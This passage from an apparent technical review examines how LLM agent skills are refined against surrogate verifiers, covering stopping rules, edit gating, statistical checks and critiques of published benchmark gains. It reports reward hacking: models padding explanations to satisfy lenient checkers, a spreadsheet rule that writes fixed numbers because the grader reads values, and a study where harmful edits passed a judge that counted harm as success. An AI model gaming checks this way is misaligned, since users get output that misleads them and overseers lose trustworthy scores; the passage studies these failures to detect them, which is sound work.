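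Later researchers found that one side can get so far ahead that scores no longer guide selection, which they call disengagement. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) demonstrates this in a simple game where each player is a string of zeros and ones and the string with more ones wins. When random mutation favoured both sides equally, they improved together. When it favoured the parasites, every parasite came to beat every host it met. All hosts then scored 0 and all parasites 1, so selection no longer favoured better hosts over worse ones. Mutation alone then moved the parasites to 75 ones and the hosts to 25, too far apart for close contests to resume by chance.

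Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) note in *Caring versus Sharing* that such drift is likely to ruin populations that were already close to the best. They propose making the parasites less virulent, so that a parasite gains nothing by winning every contest. A skill verifier could similarly add a few tests at a time, so that the current skill passes some and fails others.

Tests that are too hard are less of a problem for a skill loop than for a breeding program, because the verifier explains why the skill failed. One diagnosis took the exoplanet skill from 0/15 to 15/15. Such tests are still a problem at any step that uses only the scores. For example, reSolve chooses which candidates survive by score alone, so the choice is arbitrary if they all score 0.

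Tests that are too easy are the greater danger for a skill, since passing all of them produces no diagnosis. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the effect of an overly easy check when training a model's weights. They trained a small model to explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request, for example by citing the user's role or the target domain. An exact program computed which features decided each case, which gave them a true score for each explanation. One of their checkers scored only whether the model named the right decision. The model did so almost from the start, so the checker's score reached 1.000 and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its true score went from 0.731 to 0.714, while training with the exact program raised it to 0.871.

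A surrogate verifier's tests can be wrong, as in the exoplanet run. Hillis didn't have this problem because anyone can see whether a list is in order, so his parasites could only be too hard or too easy. Remedies from the older literature make the tests gentler or more varied, which doesn't correct a test that expects the wrong answer.

The generator and verifier can also cycle between the same flawed rules. Suppose one household's water meter rolls over from 99,940 to 25, which is 85 units, and a second household has the replaced meter, which went from 40,210 to 350. The original rule treats every drop in the reading as a rollover, which is right for the first house and wrong for the second. The verifier adds a test for the second house, and the generator switches to treating every drop as a new meter that started at 0. This gives 350 for the second house but wrongly gives 25 for the first.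 If the verifier then writes a new suite that tests only the latest complaint, the generator may go back to the original rule. The loop can repeat this until it runs out of rounds, with each version passing the test written in response to the previous one.

Cartlidge and Bullock mention a technique called the hall of fame, which retains strong past opponents and keeps testing against them. The equivalent for a skill is a suite that never drops a valid test. With both houses in the suite, each of the two rules would score 1/2, and the generator would have to find a rule that distinguishes a rollover from a replacement. The CoEvoSkills formula doesn't require the verifier to keep its old tests. *SkillGen* (2026) gives skill writers a more direct warning by running the agent with and without the skill on the same inputs and reporting which failures the skill repaired and which successes it broke.

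Finally, a loop can stall, producing new versions that change the text but not the result, as the exoplanet run did until the generator switched algorithms. OpenSkill's software ends a session after three idle or ten stale episodes. An implementer could add a more specific check that refers the problem to a person when the same test fails in three successive versions. Either the generator can't solve the problem or the test is wrong, and more rounds won't fix either.

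### What the curves look like in weight training

Weight training takes hundreds of small steps, so it gives much smoother score curves than a loop of three or five rewrites. In the best-known curves, published by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022, a model was optimised against a learned reward, and its score from a second, more trusted model rose and then fell. Two studies from 2026 found the same rise and fall with checkers closer to those in a skill loop.

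In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A verifier model checked each answer against the question's rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged met. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, which were not used in training, judged the same answers.

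With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong verifier, it was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the weak verifier were rejected by all three panel members. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% over the run, while with the strong verifier it stayed between 15% and 21%. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact step of the peak means little.

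The weak verifier's reward was no guide to when the panel's score had peaked, because in every run the reward was highest at the end of training or one evaluation earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes less compute than the panel. It compares the probability the model gives a good answer with and without the rubric in its prompt, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. A skill loop doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the signal can't be used there without modification.

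Arunkumar and colleagues compared a wider range of checkers. All the runs below started from a true score of 0.731 and lasted 150 steps:

| Checker used in training | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Language model that reads off the cited features | 0.865 |
| Exact program with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| Exact program with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
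| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Rewards citing the features that matter, ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Rewards citing enough features to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

The checker in the last row gave the model 0.940 on the held-out cases, but the model's true score on them was 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. In one, it cited eight features when three decided the case, and the checker accepted the explanation because those three were among the eight.

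Arunkumar and colleagues conclude from these runs that lenient checkers do more damage than harsh ones that rank answers equally badly. When they repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the padding checker again did harm in all ten runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. The damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, much smaller than the 0.218 in the original set, and they could not find out why. If the choice is between a checker that is too harsh and one that is too lenient, they advise the harsh one.

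That advice is doubtful for skills because a wrong test in a skill loop fails every correct version in the same way, whereas random wrong rejections in weight training partly cancel out over many examples. The part that does carry over supports Moya and colleagues' argument about training logs. The checker inside the loop can't show where the peak is, so someone has to measure it from outside.

### Stopping rules

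The simplest protection is a small cap on the number of rounds. OpenSkill's scores peaked at three rounds, the BFCL skills gained nothing after two revisions, and Zhang and colleagues report diminishing returns after three hidden-test calls. Three rounds is a sensible limit for a loop with only a surrogate verifier. A loop with real tests can run more, because the tests keep a bad revision from replacing a better version. Extra rounds also cost money. OpenSkill's refinement stage used about 727,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per SkillsBench task, over an average of three rounds.

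A cap is a guess about where the peak lies. Finding the peak in a particular run requires a second checker whose results never reach the generator or the verifier. For the water-meter skill, this checker could use 20 old sets of readings for which the utility knows the correct totals. A fresh agent would produce a report for each set, and a script would compare the report's totals with the correct ones.

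The second checker should not simply repeat the first one's criteria. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer and less accurate. The rubric gave little weight to either fault, so a stricter checker using the same rubric would have missed the problem.

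The loop should stop when the inside score holds or rises while the outside score falls by more than chance would explain. If a skill succeeds 70% of the time and each round tests it on 20 reports, its score will drop by ten points or more from one round to the next about 30% of the time, even if the skill hasn't changed. A drop of 25 points or more happens about 6% of the time.

When the loop ends, for whatever reason, it should return the version with the best outside score. "No skill" belongs among the candidates, since five and ten rounds of OpenSkill left the agent below that mark. The rules fit together like this:

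```
version[0] = no skill
outside[0] = outside checker's score without a skill

for n = 1 to 5:
    version[n] = generator's next version   # sees only the verifier's diagnoses
    loop[n]    = surrogate verifier's score
    outside[n] = outside checker's score    # goes to nobody in the loop
    if n > 1 and loop[n] >= loop[n-1]
             and outside[n] <= max(outside[1..n-1]) - 0.25:
        stop

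return the version with the highest outside score (the earliest, if tied)
```

Here is an invented run, in which the verifier adds tests after every full pass:

| Version | Surrogate verifier | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | none | 8/20 |
| 1 | 7/12 | 11/20 |
| 2 | 12/12 | 15/20 |
| 3 | 15/15 | 14/20 |
| 4 | 19/19 | 10/20 |

Judging by the verifier's scores alone, the skill seems to keep improving, since it passes more tests each time. The outside score drops by one report at version 3, which is not meaningful. At version 4 it is five reports below its best, so the loop stops and returns version 2. This could still be a false alarm. False alarms like this happen somewhat more than 6% of the time, because the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

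Comparing versions on the same cases reduces the noise, but scores can also shift between sessions. *VISE* (2026) evaluated CoEvoSkills twice on SkillsBench. The score fell from 52.4 to 46.4, but the score of the agent without skills fell almost as far, so the gain stayed at about ten points. Comparing a first-round score from one session with a second-round score from the other would have shown a six-point decline unrelated to the skill. It is safer to rerun the best earlier version and the agent without a skill alongside each new version.

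*Prompt2Skill* (2026) builds this comparison into the loop. In each round it runs the current skill and several proposed revisions on the same fresh batch of cases, and subtracts the number of cases each revision loses from the number it wins. The revision with the largest net gain replaces the current skill only if it also meets the acceptance criterion. Because every batch is new, a revision can't win by memorising the failures it was written to fix. This matters because the feedback to the writer can include the correct answers. At the end, it uses a separate set of cases, frozen throughout, to choose which skill to export.

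A company with 20 solved reports doesn't have enough cases for fresh batches. It can reuse the same 20 in every round, as in the run above, but each decision to stop or go back makes the winning score a little less trustworthy. Version 2's score of 15/20 is probably too high, since that version won partly because its runs happened to go well. To learn how often the skill succeeds, the company has to run it on reports that weren't used to choose it.

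## Deciding whether to keep a refined skill

A refined skill is worth keeping if agents do better with it than with the version it replaced, and better than with no skill at all. The loop's own scores can't establish this, because the loop used them to choose the skill. Some published methods skip this check. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares several ways of improving skills from experience, SkillX saves changes to its skill library without testing whether they improve performance.

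A more careful decision takes five steps:

1. Freeze the package and let fresh agents use it several times.
2. Run the same cases without the skill, and count what the skill repaired and what it broke.
3. Accept an edit only if it helps on cases that played no part in writing it.
4. Find out whether the skill caused a failure before editing the skill to fix it.
5. Try the skill on new inputs before reusing it.

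### Frozen packages and fresh agents

Liu and colleagues built the first step into reSolve and called it solve-and-reproduce. One session, the producer, gets the instruction, the input files and, in the main experiments, the curated skill. It can work on the task interactively, then saves what it has learned in a directory. The software freezes this directory, restores the original input files in a new container and gives the directory to a fresh agent running on the same model. The hidden tests check only the files this second agent produces. A skill that depended on a cleaned data file left in the producer's workspace would fail here.

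A pass under this protocol means that one fresh agent succeeded once. After the search, Liu and colleagues therefore ran each finished package three more times, with up to 30 minutes and 80 steps per run. Of the 85 tasks with at least two recorded results, 20 got different rewards from the same package in the same environment. Across all 86 tasks, the 258 runs in each condition ended as follows:

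| Skill | Passed every hidden test | Finished, but failed the tests | Timed out or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 160 | 26 |
| Curated | 148 | 93 | 17 |
| Refined | 169 | 76 | 13 |

Most failures would go unnoticed in ordinary use. With the refined packages, 76 of the 89 failed runs finished normally and left files that looked complete but didn't pass. On a gravitational-wave detection task, two agents turned the package's recipe into one script and passed. The third found the same package but tried several signal models and assembled a results file by hand from separate runs, and its values failed the tests.

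On 14 tasks, one run passed and another scored zero without any recorded error, and the failed run took more steps on 11 of them. Sometimes the extra steps caused the failure. On a scheduling task, one agent ran the solver in the package, which would have passed, and then spoiled the result with later "repairs". Another run failed on an earthquake task because the agent joined two search commands so that the second ran only if the first succeeded. The first failed, so the agent never looked in the folder that held the skill.

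Liu and colleagues recommend packages that leave the agent fewer decisions. The package should name one script to run first, state its paths and outputs, and fix any random seeds. The agent should also save the first valid result so later steps can't destroy it. Someone can make these changes after reading the failed runs, without knowing anything more about the task.

A skill that works only 37% of the time passes three runs out of three about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, ten passes out of ten rule out any success rate below about 74%. For the water-meter skill, ten runs on ten different months are better evidence than ten runs on one month, which show only whether agents are consistent on that month.

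### What the skill repaired and what it broke

A high pass rate doesn't show that the skill helped, because the agent might have passed without it. SkillGen measures the difference by running the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill. A repair is a task that the agent fails without the skill and passes with it, and a regression is the reverse. The net gain is the number of repairs minus the number of regressions.

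SkillGen first runs the agent without a skill on a set of training tasks. A model compares each failure with the most similar success and writes a skill from the differences. SkillGen holds back 30% of the training tasks for verification, stores the agent's results on them without a skill, and runs every candidate skill on the same tasks. The model then gets a summary of what to keep, remove, add and emphasise. After up to eight rounds, SkillGen picks the candidate with the largest net gain and activates it only if that gain is at least two tasks and at least 5% of the verification tasks. Otherwise the agent works without a skill.

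The main experiment tested 80 combinations of model and benchmark on held-out tasks. Scores rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five, and the average gain per model ranged from 3.3 to 10.1 points. A skill rejected by the gate counts as no change, so some losses were recorded as zeros. On a programming benchmark, for instance, a rejected skill would have cut the score of the small model Qwen-2.5-7B from 25.3% to 16.0%. In *SkillGen*'s ablation on two other benchmarks, every model scored lower without the gate.

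Some harmful skills still passed the gate. An accepted skill for predicting the yield of chemical reactions lowered Mistral-Nemo's score from 43.3% to 20.0% on 30 new tasks, repairing three and breaking ten. That benchmark had only 30 training tasks, which leaves nine for verification, so a net gain of two was enough to pass. A larger training set doesn't remove the problem. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with 500 training tasks, an accepted skill for Llama-3.1-8B repaired 51 new tasks and broke 57.

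Suppose the water utility has 50 old reports with known totals. Without the skill the agent gets 30 right, and with it 35, a gain of ten points. Behind the gain are eight repairs and three regressions, and the other 39 reports come out the same either way. A sign test asks how surprising this split would be if the skill did nothing. In that case, each of the 11 changed reports would be as likely to be a regression as a repair, like 11 tosses of a coin:

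```
P(8 or more repairs out of 11) = (165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2048 = 0.113
two-sided p = 2 × 0.113 = 0.23
```

A useless skill would thus produce a split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, nearly a quarter of the time. A rough 95% interval for the true gain runs from −3 to +23 points. The same ten-point gain means more with more reports, or with fewer regressions:

| Reports | Repairs | Regressions | Two-sided p |
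|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 16 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 150 | 24 | 9 | 0.01 |

The sample size for the test is the number of reports, so running ten reports five times each gives a sample of ten, not 50. Repeated runs on the same report should be combined into a single result before the test.

SkillGen's gate would accept the skill in this example, because the net gain of five exceeds the required three. If 11 results change at random, a useless skill gets a net gain of three or more 27% of the time. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises that risk. All eight are also compared with the same stored results without a skill, so if the agent did unusually badly in those runs, every candidate looks better than it is. SkillGen's curves show how much selection raises the score. On the verification tasks, the candidate from round eight scored on average 3.1 points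 below the agent with no skill, while the best candidate up to that round scored 8.1 points above it. The 8.1 figure overstates the skill's benefit, because SkillGen chose the skill using the same tasks.

The utility doesn't have to drop the skill because of a p-value of 0.23. With eight repairs and three regressions, an improvement is still more likely than a loss. That may be enough for a summary that a person reads anyway, but probably not for bills. In either case, someone should examine the three regressions and run those reports several more times with and without the skill. If the skill reliably doubles one household's reported consumption, the average gain matters much less.

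### Gating each edit on unseen cases

The same comparison can decide whether to keep a single edit during refinement, provided that whoever writes the edits has not seen the cases. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides each benchmark into three sets. The method learns from the training set, accepts or rejects edits on the selection set, and uses the test set only for the reported scores.

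In each step, the agent attempts a batch of training tasks, usually 40, with the current skill. A second model, the optimizer, reads the successes and failures in groups of eight and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. It ranks the proposals, and the software applies at most the top four per step at the start of training and the top two towards the end. The agent then attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill. The software keeps the edits only if the score rises, so it rejects ties. It sends rejected edits back to the optimizer, along with the loss they caused, to stop it proposing them again during the same pass through the training set.

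With GPT-5.5 in plain chat, the average test score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with one. The finished skills were short, at 379 to 1,995 tokens, and each contained one to four accepted updates. Yang and colleagues call the small number of updates direct evidence that the gate has a real effect.

A gate would accept about as few edits even if none of them had any effect. Suppose 16 useless revisions each get a random score, and the gate keeps a revision only when it sets a new record. The first has a one-in-two chance of beating the starting skill, the next has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on, so the gate accepts about 2.4 revisions on average. The test scores are much better evidence that the edits helped. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the score rose from 41.8% to 80.7%, which lucky records could not explain.

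No experiment in the paper removes the gate, so its share of the gain is unknown. On three benchmarks, removing the limit on edits lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points, and removing the memory of rejected edits lowered them by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

The test sets were also probably less separate from development than the design intends. On all three of those benchmarks, the main score for GPT-5.5 equals the best score from a series of trials with different settings. On LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about mathematical theorems, the main score is 66.9%, the result with a limit of eight edits. The default limit of four gave 61.3% in one comparison and 56.5% in another. If Yang and colleagues chose the settings by their test scores, they selected on the test set even though the optimizer never saw it. Even 56.5% is far above the 37.6% without a skill, so there is still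 a gain, but the reported gain could be several points too large.

A gate on new cases also can't expose a fault that those cases share with the training set. For spreadsheets, SkillOpt learned a rule that when the grader reads cell values, the agent should write finished numbers, even if the instruction mentions formulas such as XLOOKUP. The selection tasks use the same grader, so the rule raises the score there too, but a person who asked for a formula gets a number that doesn't update when the data changes. The rule printed for the mathematics questions is to prefer the option with the stronger result, the same habit that Nie and colleagues traced to a bias in the answer key.

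The judge matters as much as the selection cases. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran SkillOpt's gate with a judge that, on some tasks, counted completing a harmful objective as success. An edit that helped the agent do harm could then pass validation and become a permanent part of the skill. For an ordinary skill, this suggests checking a few selection cases by hand and judging the output by what a user would want from it.

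### Whether the skill caused the failure

Editing a skill can only help if the skill contributed to the failure. *VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which refines skills for program verification, checks this first. Its agent adds statements to a program about what each part must guarantee, and a tool called a prover tries to prove them. Even when the program and statements are correct, the proof can fail because the prover isn't strong enough. If the generator changed the skill in response, it would add a lesson about a problem that didn't exist.

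VeriSkill sorts failures into four causes. The middle column below translates them to the water-meter report:

| Cause | Water-meter equivalent | What VeriSkill does |
|---|---|---|
| The task can't be done as given | The utility's own "correct" total is wrong | Leaves the skill alone |
| The tool reached its limit | A program crashes on a very large file | Leaves the skill alone |
| The agent ignored good guidance | The agent skipped the rule about the dial rolling over | Makes the guidance clearer or easier to find |
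| The skill lacks the knowledge | No rule covers a replaced meter | Adds a general rule |

The method then groups failures of the same kind and writes one lesson per group, without file names, variable names or constants from the examples. It tests the lesson on the failures that prompted it and on others of the same kind that were not used to write it. If the lesson fails either test or breaks something that worked, VeriSkill revises it and tries again. A lesson that passes goes to a separate validation set, where the skill has to score strictly higher and the agent must not have changed what any program does.

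Jia and colleagues removed the stages of their method one at a time on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, using Opus 4.8. The full method solved 57.3% of the benchmark tasks, against 14.0% with no skill. It solved 49.0% when it wrote lessons straight from the differences between failed and correct solutions, and 44.3% when it treated every failure as the skill's fault instead of sorting failures by cause. Skipping the cycle of testing and revising lessons caused the largest drop, to 36.0%.

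Sorting the failures requires comparing each failed attempt with a correct solution that people have checked. A company with a set of solved reports has something close to this. Without such solutions, a simpler check is to run the failing case without the skill. If the agent makes the same mistake, there is little reason to think an instruction in the skill caused it, though a missing instruction may have.

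The same experiments include Anthropic's skill-creator, which Jia and colleagues describe as revising a skill from self-graded feedback. It beat the agent with no skill by 20 to 25 points in three of six settings and by 4.7 points in a fourth. In the other two, both with the C verifier Frama-C, it made almost no difference (+1.3 and −1.3 points). SkillOpt-Lite, which accepts edits only after independent validation, beat skill-creator in all six settings. But EvoSkill (unrelated to CoEvoSkills, despite the latter's older name) also uses validation, and it did worse than skill-creator in five of the six. The methods differ in many other ways, so validation can't be the whole explanation, especially since it only protects against bad edits and the method still has to produce good ones.

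### Without the right answers

All the checks so far need cases with known answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *SelfEvoSkill*. Their method, first posted as SkillAudit, runs the agent twice from the same starting files, once with the skill and once without. A model then compares the two runs and looks for the passage in the skill that explains each difference. For example, if the agent pushes code straight to the main branch only when it has the skill, the skill's instruction about pushing is the first place to look, but if it does so in both runs, that instruction is probably not to blame.

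The model judges whether the agent followed the skill, whether the files meet the stated requirements, whether the skill's steps fit the task's data, and whether the skill improved the work. If it finds on any of these points that an edited skill did harm, the software restores an earlier version. As a second safeguard, a model writes a set of tests from the instruction before any revision begins, without seeing the skill or the runs. The tests then stay fixed, and the software rejects an edited skill that fails any of them, whatever the comparison found. Because the model writes the tests before any output exists, it can't copy their expected values from a wrong output.

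Two cases show the kinds of problems the comparison can find. In a task to remove authors' names from papers, the curated skill stopped any edit that left less than 80% of the text, but the task required only 60%. The method lowered the limit, and the reward rose from 0 to 1. In a task to draw a chart, the agent passed all 13 checks without the skill but only 12 with it. Revision shortened the skill from 188 lines to 50, and the agent then passed all 13 with it.

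On 89 SkillsBench tasks with Opus 4.8, Gao and colleagues report 73.9% for the revised skills, 56.7% for the curated ones and 40.9% with no skill. Each figure counts the better of two attempts per task, as scored by the hidden tests, which raises all three scores, though not equally. Suppose one skill always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a true success rate of 50%, but taking the best of two attempts gives the first 50% and the second 75%. For the revised skills, the two attempts came from two separate revisions, so this scoring in effect used the hidden tests to pick between two skills for each task. The revision process did not use the hidden tests, but the 73.9% depends on them, so a company without them would get a lower rate.

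A single pair of runs is also weak evidence because the two runs can differ by chance. If an agent makes some mistake half the time whatever the skill contains, only one run will have the mistake in half of all pairs. Gao and colleagues tested the value of the run without the skill by replacing it with a second run that used the skill. The mean reward fell from 64.0% to 59.4%, or about four tasks out of 89, and they give no interval for the difference. The 64.0% is also the score of their version with only one round of revision, nine points below the full method, so the comparison probably doesn't show how much the pairing adds over several rounds.

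Changes in an agent's behaviour are a weak guide to changes in its results. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared paired runs on software tasks and found 522 instances in which a skill had influenced the agent's behaviour, but the average pass rate changed by only 0.3 points. A skill can lead an agent to the right file and also prompt it to write an unwanted one, and the two effects can cancel out. Comparing runs without known answers is useful for finding passages of the skill to edit, but a few cases with known answers are more useful for deciding whether to keep it.

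A better skill also doesn't guarantee a better run. Gao and colleagues examined 25 tasks on which the revised skill still failed. In 14, the skill contained the right guidance but the agent didn't follow it correctly. In five, the revision was wrong or harmful, in four, the method hadn't found a useful passage to edit, and in the last two, the records were unclear. For the 14, adding another rule to the skill would probably help little, but a script that carries out the step might help more.

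### A procedure or a stored solver

All 77 packages that reSolve's search retained contain at least one executable file, although the method doesn't require one. When Liu and colleagues ran saved scripts without an agent, the scripts scored 71.4%, compared with 74.9% for the full system.

The real difference is smaller, and may even favour the scripts. The 74.9% comes after a rule that keeps the better-scoring of the refined and curated skills for each task, based on the same three runs per skill that produce the score. If two skills both succeed half the time, the better of their two three-run averages is 66% on average, so the rule adds points even when the skills are equally good. Out of 258 runs, agents that read the refined packages fully passed 169 before the rule was applied and 188 after it. The scripts alone fully passed 177, more than the agents did without the rule, so on these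 tasks having an agent read the package added nothing to running a script.

One reading is that the search produced reliable procedures. Most of the runs that failed went wrong where an agent had a choice to make, and a script leaves it fewer choices. The scripts' verdicts also varied across the three runs on only three tasks, whereas agents with the refined packages had mixed results on 21. On this reading, the script in the water-meter package is better than four written rules because it carries out the procedure instead of relying on the agent to follow it correctly.

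Alternatively, each package may be a stored solver for one task. reSolve refined every skill on one task and then scored it on the same input files, so a script with a stored answer would also pass. Such a script would give the same verdict every time, so consistency doesn't distinguish the two readings. Liu and colleagues openly describe their setting as building a deliverable for a single workspace. The 71.4% is a fair measure of solved tasks in that setting, but it doesn't measure reuse.

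New inputs would separate the two readings. For the water-meter skill, the utility can run the script on next month's file:

| Result on the new file | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct totals | The script calculates them |
| A total that belongs to the old file | The script contains stored answers |
| A crash, or missing meters | The script fits only one file layout |
| Correct except for a few meters | The procedure lacks a rule for an unusual case |

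An agent might still help only if the script crashes, because it could read the error and adapt the script to a renamed column. Running both the script alone and an agent with the package on the new file would show how much the agent helps. If no new file with known answers exists, someone can make one. For the water meters, they can choose each household's consumption first and calculate the readings from it. For the exoplanet task, they can take the light curve of a star with no known planet and add dips at a chosen period.

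Reading the package is an easier first check. *SkillEvolver* (2026) requires a separate agent session with a clean context to approve each candidate. This auditor looks for hardcoded values, wording borrowed from one training example, and claims that no run supports. It also checks whether an agent could bypass the skill without anyone noticing. The audit can catch a stored answer, but it is less likely to catch a method that happens to work for the one file the skill's author had, such as a planet search limited to the periods that fit one star.

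When researchers have tested refined skills on tasks that weren't used in refinement, most of the gains have remained, but they shrink as the new tasks become less like the old ones. Trace2Skill, by Ni and colleagues, is an early example of a method built for such a test. Yang and colleagues compared it with SkillOpt on six benchmarks. With GPT-5.5, Trace2Skill raised scores on new tasks in all six, by 3.7 to 32.6 points. With the older GPT-5.4, it raised scores on five and lowered the ALFWorld score by 2.3 points. Trace2Skill has no validation gate, and SkillOpt scored higher in all 12 comparisons.

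SkillOpt's own transfer tests go further, because they also change the model, the agent software or the benchmark:

| Skill refined on | Used on | No skill | Transferred skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5 in Codex | Same benchmark, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | 22.1% | 81.8% |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 | Same benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1% | 45.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 | Same benchmark, GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5% | 26.5% |
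| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | Omni-MATH (the same field), GPT-5.4 | 56.6% | 60.3% |

The first row has the most impressive result, but it also involved the least change. The model, the kind of task and the grader stayed the same, so a rule about writing finished numbers would have been as useful in Claude Code as in Codex. A skill refined for the smallest model reached 42.5% on that model, so the borrowed skill brought only a small part of the possible gain. Using a skill on a different benchmark added 3.7 points, and less for the two smaller models.

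Results for the other methods are similarly mixed. VeriSkill's Dafny skill, refined with Codex, raised the scores of five other models by 15.3 to 43.7 points without further changes. SkillGen tested skills written for one model on other models in 120 combinations. The transferred skill scored at least as well as no skill in 70% of them, counting rejected skills as no change. It lowered the score in the other 30%, so each new model needs a new comparison with no skill, even if the package hasn't changed.

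All of these skills came from dozens or hundreds of tasks, while CoEvoSkills and reSolve refine a separate skill for each task. An edit that has to help with many tasks can't easily be just the answer to one of them. A utility that wants to reuse its skill can get some of the same protection by refining it on several months of readings at once and withholding the latest month from everyone who edits the skill until the final check.

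## How far the published gains hold up

Three published methods refine skills against a surrogate verifier and report results on SkillsBench. CoEvoSkills beat the curated skills by 17.6 points and reSolve beat them by 14.8, while OpenSkill finished 0.9 points below them. The papers differ in what their baselines received, how much they used the hidden tests, and how they counted a success.

### What CoEvoSkills' 40 points consist of

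Zhang and colleagues tested eight conditions on 85 SkillsBench tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| Condition | Pass rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refined skills, full method | 71.1% | 5 |
| Curated skills | 53.5% | 5 |
| Background documents, no skill | 42.4% | 1 |
| Hidden-test verdicts, no surrogate verifier | 41.1% | 1 |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 34.1% | 5 |
| Skills written in one pass | 32.0% | 5 |
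| The same, with a step-by-step prompt | 30.7% | 5 |
| No skill | 30.6% | 5 |

The evaluation left out two tasks for reasons unrelated to the scores. One needs live Google accounts and the other needs a graphics processor.

Refined skills raised the pass rate by 40.5 points over no skill, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the refinement loop. But the generator also had background documents on each task's subject, while the agent without a skill had only the instruction and the task's files. Reading the documents raised the pass rate from 30.6% to 42.4% without any skill. That accounts for 11.8 points, or 29% of the gain, so the loop added at most 28.7 points.

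It is unclear from the paper whether the other baselines had the documents. The one-pass baselines probably didn't, because a single session writes the skill and then does the task, so with the documents it should have scored close to 42%, but it stayed at 32.0% or below. The skill-creator score doesn't help settle the question, because a separate session uses the finished skill, and CoEvoSkills' own first draft was also no better than no skill, even though it drew on the documents. For the curated skills, the one small hint is that their agents received the same extra paragraph as the agents with refined skills, which mentions that background documents may come with the task. If both groups had the documents, the 17.6-point lead over curated skills is a fair comparison. If neither did, the refined skills still carried over what the generator had read.

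The row without a surrogate verifier is the best evidence for the method. With up to five hidden verdicts but no diagnoses, the generator ended at 41.1%, no better than reading the documents. Both figures come from single runs, and the one-pass baselines had a standard deviation of three to five points between runs, so the 1.3-point difference between them is within the noise. The 30-point drop from the full method is far too large to be noise. Repeated access to the hidden verdict evidently doesn't produce a good skill by itself, and the verifier's diagnoses seem to matter a great deal. However, the full method also allows up to 15 repairs between hidden-test calls, so the comparison isn't quite even.

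Zhang and colleagues did not run the opposite experiment, which would keep the surrogate verifier and remove the hidden verdict. A company without a test suite would have to use that setup.

### Why 88% became 71%

As noted earlier, 75 of the 85 tasks (88%) passed the hidden tests during refinement, but only 71.1% of the later runs did.

Lack of time is an unlikely cause, since Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,000 seconds per task during refinement and 7,200 seconds afterwards. They ran ten tasks at once in the later stage, up from four, which could have slowed some runs, but the extra time should more than make up for that.

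Lucky passes alone can explain the whole difference. Suppose 55 of the 85 final skills always work and the other 30 work one time in five, however often the generator revises them. With five hidden-test calls, each weak skill has a 67% chance of passing at least once, so about 20 of the 30 would pass. The loop would then count 75 tasks as solved, and the later pass rate would be (55 + 6)/85, or 71.8%. Other mixtures would also fit.

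The later runs remove most of this luck, but the refined skills still have another advantage because the loop wrote and scored each one on the same task, with the same input files and hidden tests. The generator's prompt encourages a close fit to the task by calling for scripts that "ground your logic in actual input values rather than abstract heuristics" and describing the skills as lasting only for the current task.

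The curated skills had to meet a stricter standard, since Li and colleagues ban task-specific values and had contributors write from existing expertise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can create better skills than humans, but they are comparing packages fitted to one task with packages meant for a whole class of tasks. A person who could revise a curated skill against the same task, with a pass or fail after each attempt, would probably improve it too. SkillsBench's own leakage check could easily show how many of the refined packages contain task-specific values, though scoring them on new input files would be a better test.

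Zhang and colleagues have a second explanation for the lead over curated skills, which they call human-machine cognitive misalignment. The idea is that people write workflows that suit people and not agents. Their main evidence is that curated skills lowered the pass rate in natural science. Other results point the other way:

| Source | Agents | Science tasks, no skill | With curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
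| Yan and colleagues | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 25.6% | 46.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Average of 18 combinations | 42.0% | 70.8% |

The papers sort tasks into domains differently, so their science groups aren't identical. But curated skills help most in natural science in the newest SkillsBench, so the reported harm more likely comes from a few tasks in one version of the benchmark than from a general mismatch between people and agents. Results for single domains are also fragile. CoEvoSkills' largest lead over curated skills, 56.9 points, was in finance, which has nine tasks in the newest version, so each task is worth 11 points.

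### Skills from one model in the hands of another

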